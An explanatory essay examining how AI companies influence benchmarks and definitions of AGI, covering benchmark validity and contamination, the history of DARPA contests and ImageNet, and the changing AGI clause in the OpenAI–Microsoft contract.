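# Who defines machine intelligence: company influence over AI benchmarks and definitions of AGI

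## What a benchmark is and what the critics claim

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, programming problems or pieces of office work. Model builders, the organisations that train and release AI models, are mostly companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta. They publish benchmark scores when they announce a new model. Leaderboards publicly rank systems by score or by users' votes. Customers, investors, journalists and governments treat these scores and rankings as a sign of how capable AI has become.

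Several of these companies also say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as people across most kinds of task. AGI has no agreed definition or test. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

AI companies write, pay for or choose many of the tests used to judge their own products. Critics think this gives them too much say over what counts as machine intelligence. The strength of that criticism depends a good deal on how a test turns answers into a ranking.

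### From questions to a ranking

GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems that OpenAI researchers released in 2021, is a typical benchmark. A model reads a problem and writes an answer, and a program checks whether the final number matches the answer key. The model's score is the share of its answers that match, and models are ranked by score. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) splits the process into selecting the items, scoring each one and aggregating the results, and someone has to make a decision at every step.

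Suppose a test has 100 questions, some on mathematics and the rest on reading contracts. Model A gets 90% of the mathematics right and 60% of the contracts. Model B gets 70% and 85%. Their scores depend on the mix:

| Mathematics questions | Contract questions | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 84 | 73 |
| 60 | 40 | 78 | 76 |
| 40 | 60 | 72 | 79 |
| 20 | 80 | 66 | 82 |

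The two models are the same in every row, but A wins when mathematics makes up more than five-ninths of the test, and B wins when it makes up less.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports such reversals among real models, with 29.5% of pairs swapping places between science questions and questions on art and sports. The formula for averaging seems to matter less than the content of the questions. *ATLAS* (2026), which presents a benchmark for handling long texts, reports that none of 26 models moved more than three places when an ordinary average replaced the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low scores. (A model with category scores of 90, 90 and 30 would get 70 under the ordinary average and 54 under the harmonic mean.) Changing the weights can reverse the order of two models only if each is better than the other at something.

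The maker must also decide whose answers count as correct. MMLU, a test from 2020 with about 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, has a section on morals. The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* found that the questions in this section ask what is clearly wrong by "ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020". A model with another country's standards could lose points. Google's chief executive announced that a Gemini model had scored 90.0% on MMLU and was the first to outperform human experts, but that claim depends on the human baseline, meaning which experts sat the test and under what conditions. The maker should eventually retire the test, but this is hard. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told The Markup that people cling to old benchmarks because they want to compare new models with previous ones.

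### Ways a score can mislead

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Raji, Bender and colleagues made an early and influential complaint about the construct validity of benchmarks in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). The title alludes to a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world, opens a door marked "Everything Else", and finds himself outside. Raji and colleagues argue that a benchmark of "language understanding" makes a similar claim and can't meet it, even with more tasks added, because any dataset is finite, specific and tied to the setting in which it was made. Their example is GLUE, a language benchmark whose creators collected 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues, filtered them partly by practical matters such as licensing, and presented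 the remaining eight or nine as a test of general language understanding.

Every exam is finite, and people trust a driving test that covers only a few streets. But driving examiners can describe the range of roads and manoeuvres they sample from. Nobody has such a description for general ability, so nobody can say whether a given set of questions samples it well. Read this way, the argument still allows for many tests, and Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for well-defined tasks. They set AGI aside and make narrower claims about vision and language, though if their argument works there, it should apply even more strongly to AGI.

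*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. A keyword search narrowed an initial 46,114 papers to 2,189, a language model screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected the final 445. Of these, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, such as those of "harmlessness". Only 53.4% gave any justification for the test's validity, 32.4% compared models with a human baseline, and just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Without such estimates or tests, most papers give readers little help in judging whether one model's lead over another is due to chance.

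The review's figures may be less exact than their decimals imply, because when two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement was only moderate (0.524, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). A larger limitation for the question of company influence is that the review omits tests that company laboratories release without peer review. It provides good evidence of weak practice among people who write benchmarks, but none that companies do worse than universities.

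Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested the validity of 56 benchmarks by comparing how they ranked 53 models. If reasoning and knowledge are different abilities, two reasoning tests should agree with each other more than either agrees with a knowledge test. Often they did not. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing an answer format predicted similar rankings better than sharing a named concept did. Accuracy on BBQ, a popular test of social bias, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may miss it through prejudice or bad reasoning. Desai and colleagues allow that a single general ability may drive scores on many tests. That would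 count in the benchmarks' favor, but their labels would still be less informative than they seem.

A sound test can also become unreliable after its release through contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which lets the model recite answers instead of working them out. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a check in which researchers gave four base models (models before the later training that turns them into assistants) some solved examples and one test question, then let them keep generating text. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered the question, then produced the test's next questions and answers in order, in one case including a typo. It reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a coding benchmark. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, its average over 20 benchmarks dropped from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first place to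 last. The second figure is a lower bound, since the model could presumably have solved some of the leaked items without having seen them. Models from DeepSeek and Tencent lost only 1.5 and 1.3 points, so a high score need not come from leaks, although the check detects only near-verbatim reproduction. The usual safeguard is a holdout set, questions that the test's owner withholds from developers and uses to check their models' scores.

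Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less informative once people aim at it. This can happen without cheating, because developers keep the techniques that raise a score, and after a few years the surviving techniques are suited to that particular test. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) applies the law both to this tuning and to training on the test itself. Researchers can roughly gauge the effect by changing familiar tasks slightly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that the model Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0% on 89 coding tasks with altered requirements or starting code. Some of that drop may have occurred because the altered tasks were harder.

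A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with an index that approaches 1 as the leading models' scores converge. The index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models divided by the gap's expected statistical error. If the best model scores 95% and the fifth 92%, the index is 0.86 on a test of 400 questions, which counts as high. On a test of 10,000 questions it is 0.48, because a longer test can detect smaller differences. Of the 60 benchmarks studied, 29 scored high or very high. Tests with private questions did no better than public ones, but the sample included only four of them, too few to settle much. The index does not show why the leaders' scores are close. The models may have mastered the task, or the test may be too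 coarse to reveal their remaining differences.

### Four claims in one critique

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender, who also worked on the museum paper, make one of the most forceful cases against the companies. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they write that AGI is a vague term whose definitions vary "in ways that primarily suit the economic arrangements" of those trying to build it. They point to OpenAI's charter and to a leaked agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to $100 billion in profit. They also argue that promises of AGI help executives escape accountability, attract public money and hold off regulation.

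The quotations show that definitions differ and that one of them is about money, but not that anyone chose a definition for financial gain. The essay also cites Mark Zuckerberg's remark that he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition", which could reflect either carelessness or strategy. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young to argue that individually defensible choices can add up to a system in which rich laboratories collect the prestige and smaller ones fall behind. This version of the critique doesn't require bad motives, so it is a more plausible account of how people behave, but it is also harder to refute because innocent conduct no longer counts against it. It helps to split the critique into claims that evidence could weaken.

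The authorship claim is that companies make and choose the tests. Baack and colleagues found that, for benchmarks that major model builders highlighted in 2025, 43.9% of authors came from industry and 39.0% from academia. As evidence against the claim, *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) reports that the total number of benchmark authors grew from about 40 in 2016 to more than 1,800 by early 2025. But researchers can still rely on a narrow set of tests when many people write them. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) summarises work finding that research has concentrated on a few datasets from a few powerful institutions. The claim would fail if outsiders wrote most of the influential tests and also decided which results the public sees.

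Another charge, which may be called fit, is that the definitions favour what the companies sell. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* traces how the meaning of AGI narrowed from any task a human can do, including making coffee, to tasks at a computer, and then to the economically valuable ones among those. The shift followed the slow progress of robotics. Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Than the Task*, found that only 118 of 522 prominent benchmarks claim to cover any organisational side of work, such as finding out which colleague has the information or who may approve a decision. That omission favours products that are good at self-contained tasks, but such tasks are also easier to score, so the gap has an innocent explanation. Better evidence against fit would be a company that adopts a demanding definition, does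 badly by it, and keeps publicising it.

The steering claim is that researchers follow the tests, and there is historical evidence for it. Raji and colleagues recall that chess drew AI researchers in the 1960s towards deep tree search and away from other problems. Sponsors have long used this effect deliberately through the common task method, a contest in which all teams work on the same data under the same scoring rule. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports Koch and Peterson's argument that narrow benchmarks are partly to blame for the decline of several older methods after deep learning took off around 2014. The obvious rival explanation is that deep learning worked better. Knowing whether the abandoned methods did well on problems that no popular benchmark covered would help separate the two explanations. The steering claim would look weak if researchers kept pursuing such methods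 whatever the leaderboards rewarded. Even critics tend to want benchmarks kept. *Position* (2026) argues that ideas should matter more than scores, but it calls benchmarks "indispensable infrastructure".

The last criticism is exaggeration, the claim that scores overstate ability. It is the easiest to check, because an independent evaluator (a body that tests models it did not build, such as METR, Epoch AI or a government institute) can write fresh questions and see whether the scores hold. David Rein of METR told Science News in 2025 that people can learn little about real-world capability from published benchmark results, but can reasonably use them to compare models. Scores can also understate ability, since a strict answer format or a faulty answer key will lower a capable model's score. Hanna and Bender describe chatbots as programs proficient at one thing, predicting words, but that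 description is now a poor guide to performance. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's score dropped from 83.8% to 68.0% on altered coding tasks, but the model still produced a lot of working software.

Evidence for one of these claims often has no bearing on the next. OpenAI researchers wrote HumanEval, but the model that had memorised nearly all of it came from Baidu, a competitor, so OpenAI did not gain from the inflated score. GSM8K is also OpenAI's, and Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid for grade-school mathematics, though they suspect that contamination has since raised the scores. A university with no commercial motive could still write a test that leads a whole field to focus on a trivial problem.

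### The basic reply

Every test reflects its makers' choices, so a company's test is not especially flawed just because the company made those choices. Raji and colleagues, who are among the critics, themselves argue that no dataset is neutral, which must include datasets from universities and governments. Makers of a technology also often know best what to measure, since they see its failures early and know which differences matter in use. Netflix, for example, was well placed to define a better film recommendation when it ran a public contest to improve its recommendations from 2006 to 2009. Meredith Ringel Morris of Google DeepMind similarly defends her team's grading of AGI as "a very practical, empirical definition" in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*.

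This seems right as an answer to the objection about authorship alone, but it is much weaker against the objections about fit and exaggeration. Netflix was buying the recommendation system it tested, so a bad test would have left it with bad recommendations. But a company that advertises its own model's score is selling the model, and a flattering test doesn't hurt it until customers notice.

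## DARPA contests and ImageNet: shared tests before the AI companies set them

Like Netflix, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was a buyer testing what it hoped to use. DARPA funds research for the US military, and in 1987 it began running contests in speech recognition, which converts recorded speech into text. Company laboratories competed alongside universities, but DARPA chose the problems and another government body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), scored the results. For the next 25 years, government agencies and universities set many of the tests that mattered most to AI researchers. That period is useful for checking the steering claim because it shows how far a shared test can redirect research when no AI company controls it.

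### How DARPA scored speech recognition

Under the common task method, every team trained its system on the same recordings and their correct transcripts. At test time, NIST gave the teams recordings it had held back, without transcripts, and scored all the output with one formula. The teams then met to explain how their systems worked. Liberman (2018), in *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, counts these frequent meetings, along with the shared data and scoring, as a critical part of AI's move from hand-written rules to machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from examples.

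The formula was the word error rate, (S + D + I) / N, where N is the number of words in the correct transcript. S is the number of words the system replaced, D the number it dropped and I the number it added. If the speaker said "list the ships that will reach port before the storm", N would be 10.

| System's output | S | D | I | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| list ships that will not reach port before a storm | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30% |
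| list the ships that will not reach port before the storm | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| list ships that will reach port before storm | 0 | 2 | 0 | 20% |

In the first output, the system dropped one "the", changed the other to "a" and added "not", making three errors in ten words. The second output has the lowest error rate, but its added "not" makes it a request for the wrong ships. The third has twice that error rate but would still get the user the right list.

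Researchers at the time knew the measure was crude, according to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI research based on archives and 45 interviews. The measure ignored a word's meaning and its importance to the sentence, but it was good enough to settle an argument between two approaches to speech recognition. The 1987 contest had two entrants, Carnegie Mellon University's system, built on hand-written rules, and a hidden Markov model from the company BBN Technologies. A hidden Markov model learns from recordings how likely one speech sound is to follow another and what each tends to sound like. Theoretically minded linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". BBN's model won narrowly, to everyone's surprise, and when five more teams joined the following year it beat the rule-based system decisively.

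Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives a gloomier account, in which the 1987 result helped bring on a 25-year drought in AI funding. That may be true of some work on hand-written rules, but DARPA had only just resumed funding speech and language research, and the contests had made that possible.

### What DARPA wanted and what it missed

DARPA had funded AI for more than two decades with few checks. J. C. R. Licklider, who directed its early computing work, believed in funding people rather than projects. In 1963 the agency gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) $2.2 million, and it gave similar sums to a few elite universities every year. Many of the officials in charge could not judge the science. According to a DARPA-commissioned history cited by Koch and Peterson, programme managers in the 1980s assessed a presentation by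 watching the speaker and the other grant-holders for body language, perspiration and nervousness.

By the late 1980s the companies selling expert systems, programs that reason from hand-written if-then rules, had promised far more than they could deliver. Speech recognition had an even worse reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and funders largely stayed away until the mid-1980s. Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, persuaded them to return by promising to measure results. (Koch and Peterson credit his colleague Allen Sears with the idea and Wayne with carrying it out.) *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) says that no other kind of programme could have found funding in America at the time. A speaker at the annual meeting of the American Association for the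 Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011) said that DARPA's contests began as insurance against fraud and turned out to be a very good way of sharing technical knowledge.

Accounts differ on how closely DARPA tied funding to scores. Koch and Peterson describe the grant as the winner's prize. Liberman and Wayne's article, according to the summary published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), describes strong funding over several years for teams working in parallel. Either way, a team had to keep lowering its error rate to stay in DARPA's favour.

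DARPA also defined progress by its own needs. Its early speech contests used spoken questions to a database of naval ships. A parallel series on understanding text began with navy messages and moved on to news reports of terrorism in Latin America. DARPA decided which problems counted and how to divide them into tasks. Koch and Peterson argue that AI came to mean better scores on problems of military or commercial use. A theory of how people understand speech counted in these contests only if it lowered the error rate. DARPA was therefore defining intelligence by what it wanted to buy before companies were accused of defining it to suit their products.

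DARPA's tests did not serve DARPA especially well. Church and Hestness describe "Godfrey's Gap", named after the researcher Jack Godfrey, who noticed that systems did much better in standard contests than on the real tasks of their government and industry sponsors. As buyers, the sponsors had good reason to close the gap, and they funded some contests with languages that the teams did not know in advance and others with very little training data.

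### ImageNet and the turn to neural networks

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* points out that DARPA had the authority and money to make the common task method the norm in AI research. Researchers soon used it without government contests. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) traces part of this spread to David Aha, a graduate student who put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download. Researchers trained a method on one part of a dataset, tested it on the rest and compared their results. Companies were involved from early on. Bell Labs turned handwriting samples from NIST into MNIST, a test of reading single digits that became one of the best-known datasets in the field.

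Fei-Fei Li's university research group built ImageNet, first at Princeton and then at Stanford. The group collected millions of photographs from the internet and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs, to check what was in them. Academic laboratories had never had such a large labelled collection. Koch and Peterson note that the workers could earn less than the minimum wage, which researchers have since said they regret, and that a university could hardly have afforded the project otherwise.

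From 2010 to 2017 an annual contest used about 1.3 million ImageNet images in 1,000 categories. Each system named five categories for each test photograph, and the organisers marked it wrong if none of the five matched the label. Allowing five guesses was sensible because a photograph labelled "hammer" may also show a workbench. But the contest was an odd definition of seeing. More than a hundred of the categories were dog breeds, so a system could raise its score a lot by distinguishing between terriers, but it got no credit for detecting that a cup was about to fall off a table.

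In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered AlexNet in the ImageNet contest. AlexNet was a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. It got 15.3% of the test images wrong, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. Koch and Peterson call its design nearly identical to that of a network Yann LeCun built in 1989, except that the Toronto team trained theirs on graphics cards, which let them use 60 million adjustable values instead of about 10,000.

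Neural networks had been out of fashion, partly because they were slow and awkward to train. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalls "a lot of stigma" around the approach, and thinks that without ImageNet it might have caught on many years later or not at all. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) puts the start of the shift to deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, in 2013, when LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded a conference devoted to it. That year Facebook hired LeCun to start its AI laboratory, and Google hired Geoffrey Hinton, who had led the Toronto team.

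The ImageNet result suited the largest AI companies very well, although no AI company wrote the test. It showed that a known design improved a great deal with more images and more processors, and Google and Facebook had more of both than any university. This is a problem for critiques that start from who wrote a test.

### Language tests and the growing role of companies

In language research, companies helped write the tests. A team from New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind, which Google owned, released GLUE in 2018. It averaged scores on nine tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a film review is favourable. The answers stayed on a server, and anyone could submit a system's output for marking.

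Google's BERT, a language model released that October, scored 80.5. By the middle of 2019 the best systems had passed 87.1, the estimate for people. Most of the same team, now with Facebook's AI laboratory, had a replacement ready, called SuperGLUE. They looked for tasks that were easy for people but hard for BERT, and chose eight. People scored 89.8 and a strong system based on BERT scored 71.5. Systems from Microsoft and Google closed that gap around the start of 2021, less than two years later.

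Companies influenced SuperGLUE indirectly. Its makers chose questions that a Google model could not yet answer well, so that model's weaknesses influenced which language problems researchers worked on next. None of this suggests that DeepMind or Facebook bent the tests towards their own models, and Microsoft, which had no part in writing SuperGLUE, was among the first to pass the human score. Averaging scores over many tasks also favours a single general model, trained at great expense and then adjusted slightly for each task. Church and Hestness, writing in 2019, expected such models to spread for the same reason that general-purpose computer chips had: the maker can recover the cost over many uses. A company with large data centres can do well in that business, but a university department would find it hard to enter.

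In *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) tracked companies' share of what goes into AI research, such as computing power and trained researchers, and of what comes out, including the top results on leading benchmarks. Company teams, alone or with a university, had the leading model 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020. Companies' share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Thompson told MIT Sloan that people might worry about academics being priced out, and that the research showed "that's in fact happening".

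The 91% includes joint work with universities, so it overstates what companies did alone. It also shows who won the tests, not who wrote them. Winning still brings influence, because other researchers usually start from the leading method. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) cites a finding that research articles with company authors receive about twice as many citations as those without. Governments had meanwhile become much less important as funders. Koch and Peterson put US government spending on AI research in 2022 at a little over $6 billion, compared with at least $20 billion from Google, Microsoft and Meta. Kenneth Church told them that "NIST no longer matters." He had seen DARPA's contests revive his field and later worked for Baidu.

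Companies had shown in computer hardware that they could write a respectable test of their own products. In the late 1980s each manufacturer measured its computers' speed on programs of its choice, which made it hard for buyers to compare machines. John Mashey and others founded SPEC in 1988 to fix this. Under its rules every manufacturer ran the same varied collection of programs and reported the average speed-up over a reference machine. Buyers could also look up results for the programs closest to their own work. Church and Hestness report that the hardware industry widely adopted the scheme. It presumably helped that the manufacturers were rivals with an interest in catching each other's tricks, and that customers could run the programs themselves.

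### Evidence that tests steered research

If shared tests steer a field, researchers should concentrate on a few of them. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues checked this with data from Papers With Code, a website run by Facebook AI researchers that linked papers to the datasets they used. They examined 43,140 dataset usages (each being one paper using one dataset) in 26,535 papers, and more than half involved datasets from twelve institutions.

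They also measured concentration within 133 areas of research, such as face recognition, using the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. It is 0 if papers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use the same one. With n datasets, where xᵢ is the number of usages of dataset i and x̄ is the average, the version corrected for small samples is

G = n/(n − 1) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

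In a research area with four datasets, one used 70 times and the others 10 times each, the differences add up to 360. Dividing by 2n²x̄, which is 2 × 16 × 25 = 800, gives 0.45, and multiplying by 4/3 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.60. The median across research areas in 2020 was also 0.60. After adjusting for the size and age of each area, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. In the four-dataset example, a rise of that size would increase the leading dataset's share of usage by eight or nine percentage points, a moderate gain.

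Many research areas also borrowed datasets made for other tasks. Only 7.49% of papers on generating images used a dataset made for that purpose. Language research was an exception, with more datasets of its own and a slower rise in the concentration of dataset use. Governments were powerful sponsors alongside companies. Companies, the US military or the Chinese government fully funded four of the eight leading datasets in face recognition.

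Shared tests are partly meant to produce the concentration these figures measure, because researchers can't compare results unless they use the same data. Koch and colleagues accept that some gathering around one dataset is healthy. The coefficient also rises if people release many new datasets that hardly anyone adopts, even if the popular ones are no more dominant than before. The count of institutions assigns each dataset to its last author's employer, so a dataset made by several institutions counts for only one. Koch and colleagues say they have not shown that the twelve institutions shape what researchers study. Their data end before ChatGPT's release, and Meta closed Papers With Code in 2025, which makes the count hard to repeat.

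Koch and Peterson looked for signs that researchers' choice of methods was being steered. They searched 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading AI conferences for five families of methods, and estimated how often papers on each appeared. Work on neural networks rose sharply in 2013, while work on the other families stayed roughly flat, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank. Koch and Peterson call the outcome an "epistemic monoculture", after the farming of a single crop, and partly blame benchmarks for it. If a paper must beat the best score to get published, the safest plan is to make a small improvement to the current best method.

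They note that early machine-learning papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so readers could see which methods learned from little data. Those graphs were largely replaced by tables of final scores, which don't show when a method needs a thousand times as much data as its rival.

Their history also gives a good reason not to blame benchmarks alone for the field's narrowing to one family of methods. Researchers competed on accuracy for about 25 years after 1987, and several families flourished during that time. These were about equally accurate on the small datasets and slow computers of the period, so reviewers could also reward a method for explaining its answers or for having a sound theory behind it. Benchmarks had made accuracy the deciding quality, but the field narrowed only when bigger datasets and faster, cheaper computing improved one family far more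 than the others.

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) compared methods on several popular sets of tasks and found that choosing different tasks could significantly change how the methods ranked. The researchers all worked at Google or DeepMind, so the companies' own staff were among the critics. Suppose, for example, that method A beats method B on five of eight tasks and loses on the other three, always by the same margin. B would win on 16 of the 56 possible three-task benchmarks, so a benchmark maker who picked three tasks at random would rank the worse all-round method first more than a quarter of the time. *Position* cites further work in which chance differences between training runs were large enough to obscure the gains that papers reported.

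The lottery applies when results are close, and AlexNet won by a large margin in 2012. So the choice of tasks may well have decided which of many similar neural networks became standard, but it is a poor explanation for the move to neural networks.

### The case for shared tests

Before the contests, researchers had few ways to settle disagreements. Church and Hestness recall that reviewers in computational linguistics rated papers from their own school highly and the rest poorly, and that personalities seemed to matter more than facts in debates. Few papers in the field had a section evaluating their results in the early 1990s, but nearly all did ten years later.

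Shared tests also helped unfashionable ideas gain acceptance. Linguists looked down on hidden Markov models until they won in 1987 and 1988, and much of the field had given up on neural networks until 2012. In both cases, scores that everyone accepted overturned the opinion of the people who would otherwise have judged the work. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the steering claim, in which benchmarks protect whatever is already dominant. Koch and Peterson worry about monoculture, but they conclude that AI made its most dramatic progress after outsiders took over its agenda, and largely because of that takeover.

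The progress on ImageNet was also real, even though researchers put the dataset online and competed on it for years. According to statistical theory, test questions should be kept secret, and competing on public ones should have produced methods that worked only on ImageNet. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs by following the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, so the published scores had been too high, but the models finished in almost the same order. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts that benchmarks serve the interests of large companies but calls them "the mistake that made machine learning".

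That defence is much less convincing when applied to the work that researchers dropped. Church, who helped to bring statistical methods into language research in the 1990s, later wrote that he and his allies had only wanted to be included, but had ended up leaving little room for anyone else. LeCun has answered such regrets by comparing researchers who keep to methods they can explain with people who look for lost keys under a street light because it is easier to see there. But researchers who follow a leaderboard also work where progress is easiest to measure. A senior scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power was the easiest option, because it guaranteed at least some improvement, while a real breakthrough was unpredictable. With these incentives, few laboratories would have spent as much on the alternatives, so the alternatives' weak results since 2012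 are only modest evidence that they could not have worked.

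## The OpenAI and Microsoft contract: a legal definition of AGI

In 2019, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a contract under which Microsoft's rights would end once AGI was reached. They therefore had to agree on what AGI was and who would decide when it had arrived, whereas benchmark makers can usually leave "intelligence" vague without legal consequences. Hanna and Bender rely partly on this contract when they argue that definitions of AGI suit the finances of the companies building it. The two companies changed the contract's terms several times before dropping the AGI condition in 2026, and the changes show fairly well how money influenced the definition.

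### From the charter to the contract

OpenAI was a nonprofit laboratory with no product to sell when it published its charter in April 2018. The charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." OpenAI promised to make sure that such systems benefited everyone, and to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first and help it instead. Nobody outside OpenAI had an obvious way to enforce the charter, so the definition did not need to be exact.

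The definition would have been hard to apply. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a commentary from early 2026, asks whether anyone could check the claim without putting the system to work in the real economy, and points out that the economic value of many jobs is hard to define. The word "most" is also ambiguous. Suppose an economy has 100 kinds of task, and the 30 best-paid account for 60% of all wages. A system that outperforms people at only those 30 does most of the valuable work as measured by wages, but only 30% of it as measured by the number of tasks.

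In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. In its announcement, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them (quoted in Simon Willison, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, 2026). OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could choose whether to license a given technology. According to a Financial Times report summarised by The Decoder, the companies had agreed on an exception for AGI to keep a potentially very powerful technology out of commercial use.

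The contract stayed private until May 2026, when it became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the definition from the 36-page document: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work." This is the charter's wording with "systems" changed to "a system", which might have mattered in a dispute. A dozen specialised programs could arguably satisfy the charter together, while the contract seems to require one system that can do most of the work by itself.

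OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to declare AGI. Gizmodo quotes a 2023 OpenAI statement: "The board determines when we've attained AGI." Microsoft had no veto, although Fortune reported in 2019 that it had a right to a seat on that board and had not used it. If the board declared AGI, Microsoft would have no licence to the AGI, which would be the most valuable technology OpenAI had ever made. OpenAI risked less under the contract, but it depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, and a declaration that Microsoft thought dishonest would have endangered both. A declaration seemed remote in 2019, and Reuters thinks the AGI exception was probably an easy concession for Microsoft to make.

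### "Sufficient AGI" and the $100 billion

By 2023, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, Microsoft was building them into its products, and its investment in OpenAI was on its way to $13 billion. That year the companies added a further threshold to their agreement, which they called "sufficient AGI".

The Information, a technology news site, made it public in December 2024 after seeing documents OpenAI gave its investors. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits came to about $100 billion. Many people took this to be the entire definition, partly because of headlines such as Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone*.

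The profit requirement supplemented OpenAI's definition of AGI, which concerns economically valuable work. The text beneath Slashdot's headline also gives that definition, and The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit requirement as an addition to it. WIRED gave a clearer account in June 2025. OpenAI's board could still decide by itself that the company had built AGI as the charter defined it. "Sufficient AGI" was a second condition, based on profit, and Microsoft had to approve any claim that OpenAI had met it. Fortune's (2025) statement that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI therefore fits the charter's definition but not the profit condition.

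The $100 billion figure came from the caps that OpenAI's for-profit arm, set up in 2019, placed on each investor's return. The caps for the early investors added up to roughly that amount. Under the profit condition, OpenAI had to be capable of paying those investors in full before it could claim "sufficient AGI". This protected Microsoft, and it was a very high threshold for a company that projected $4 billion in revenue for 2024 and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

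Profit has almost no construct validity as a measure of intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion by placing advertisements beside a mediocre chatbot, and a brilliant system that its makers gave away would earn nothing. But a profit threshold has an advantage in a contract, because an accountant can check it, whereas no existing profession could certify that a system is better than people at most valuable work. Reuters compares the AGI clause with catastrophe bonds, which pay out to insurers after a disaster. Vague wording in one such bond led to a five-year legal fight over a hurricane in 2008, and the industry has since moved towards triggers that anyone can check, such as the wind speed at a given place. Companies that buy experimental drugs similarly tie later payments to regulatory approval by a certain date.

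OpenAI and Microsoft got only part of this advantage, because the condition concerned the *ability* to generate the profit. OpenAI could have used a forecast to claim that it met the condition, and Microsoft could have disputed the claim with a lower forecast.

It is also unclear how much a declaration of AGI would have harmed Microsoft. One of The Information's sources said that Microsoft would get access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030. If so, a declaration before then would have harmed it less than the headlines implied. Microsoft nonetheless spent much of 2025 trying to remove the clause, so its managers presumably still saw it as a risk.

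### The "Five Levels" paper

WIRED also described an unreleased paper by OpenAI researchers, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities". It set out a scale for grading AI systems instead of a single definition of AGI, on the grounds that the term was too vague and all-or-nothing. A September 2024 version put many of OpenAI's models at the lowest level, meaning they could do a wide range of tasks at least as well as a beginner. Some were approaching the next level, which included tasks that might take a trained expert an hour.

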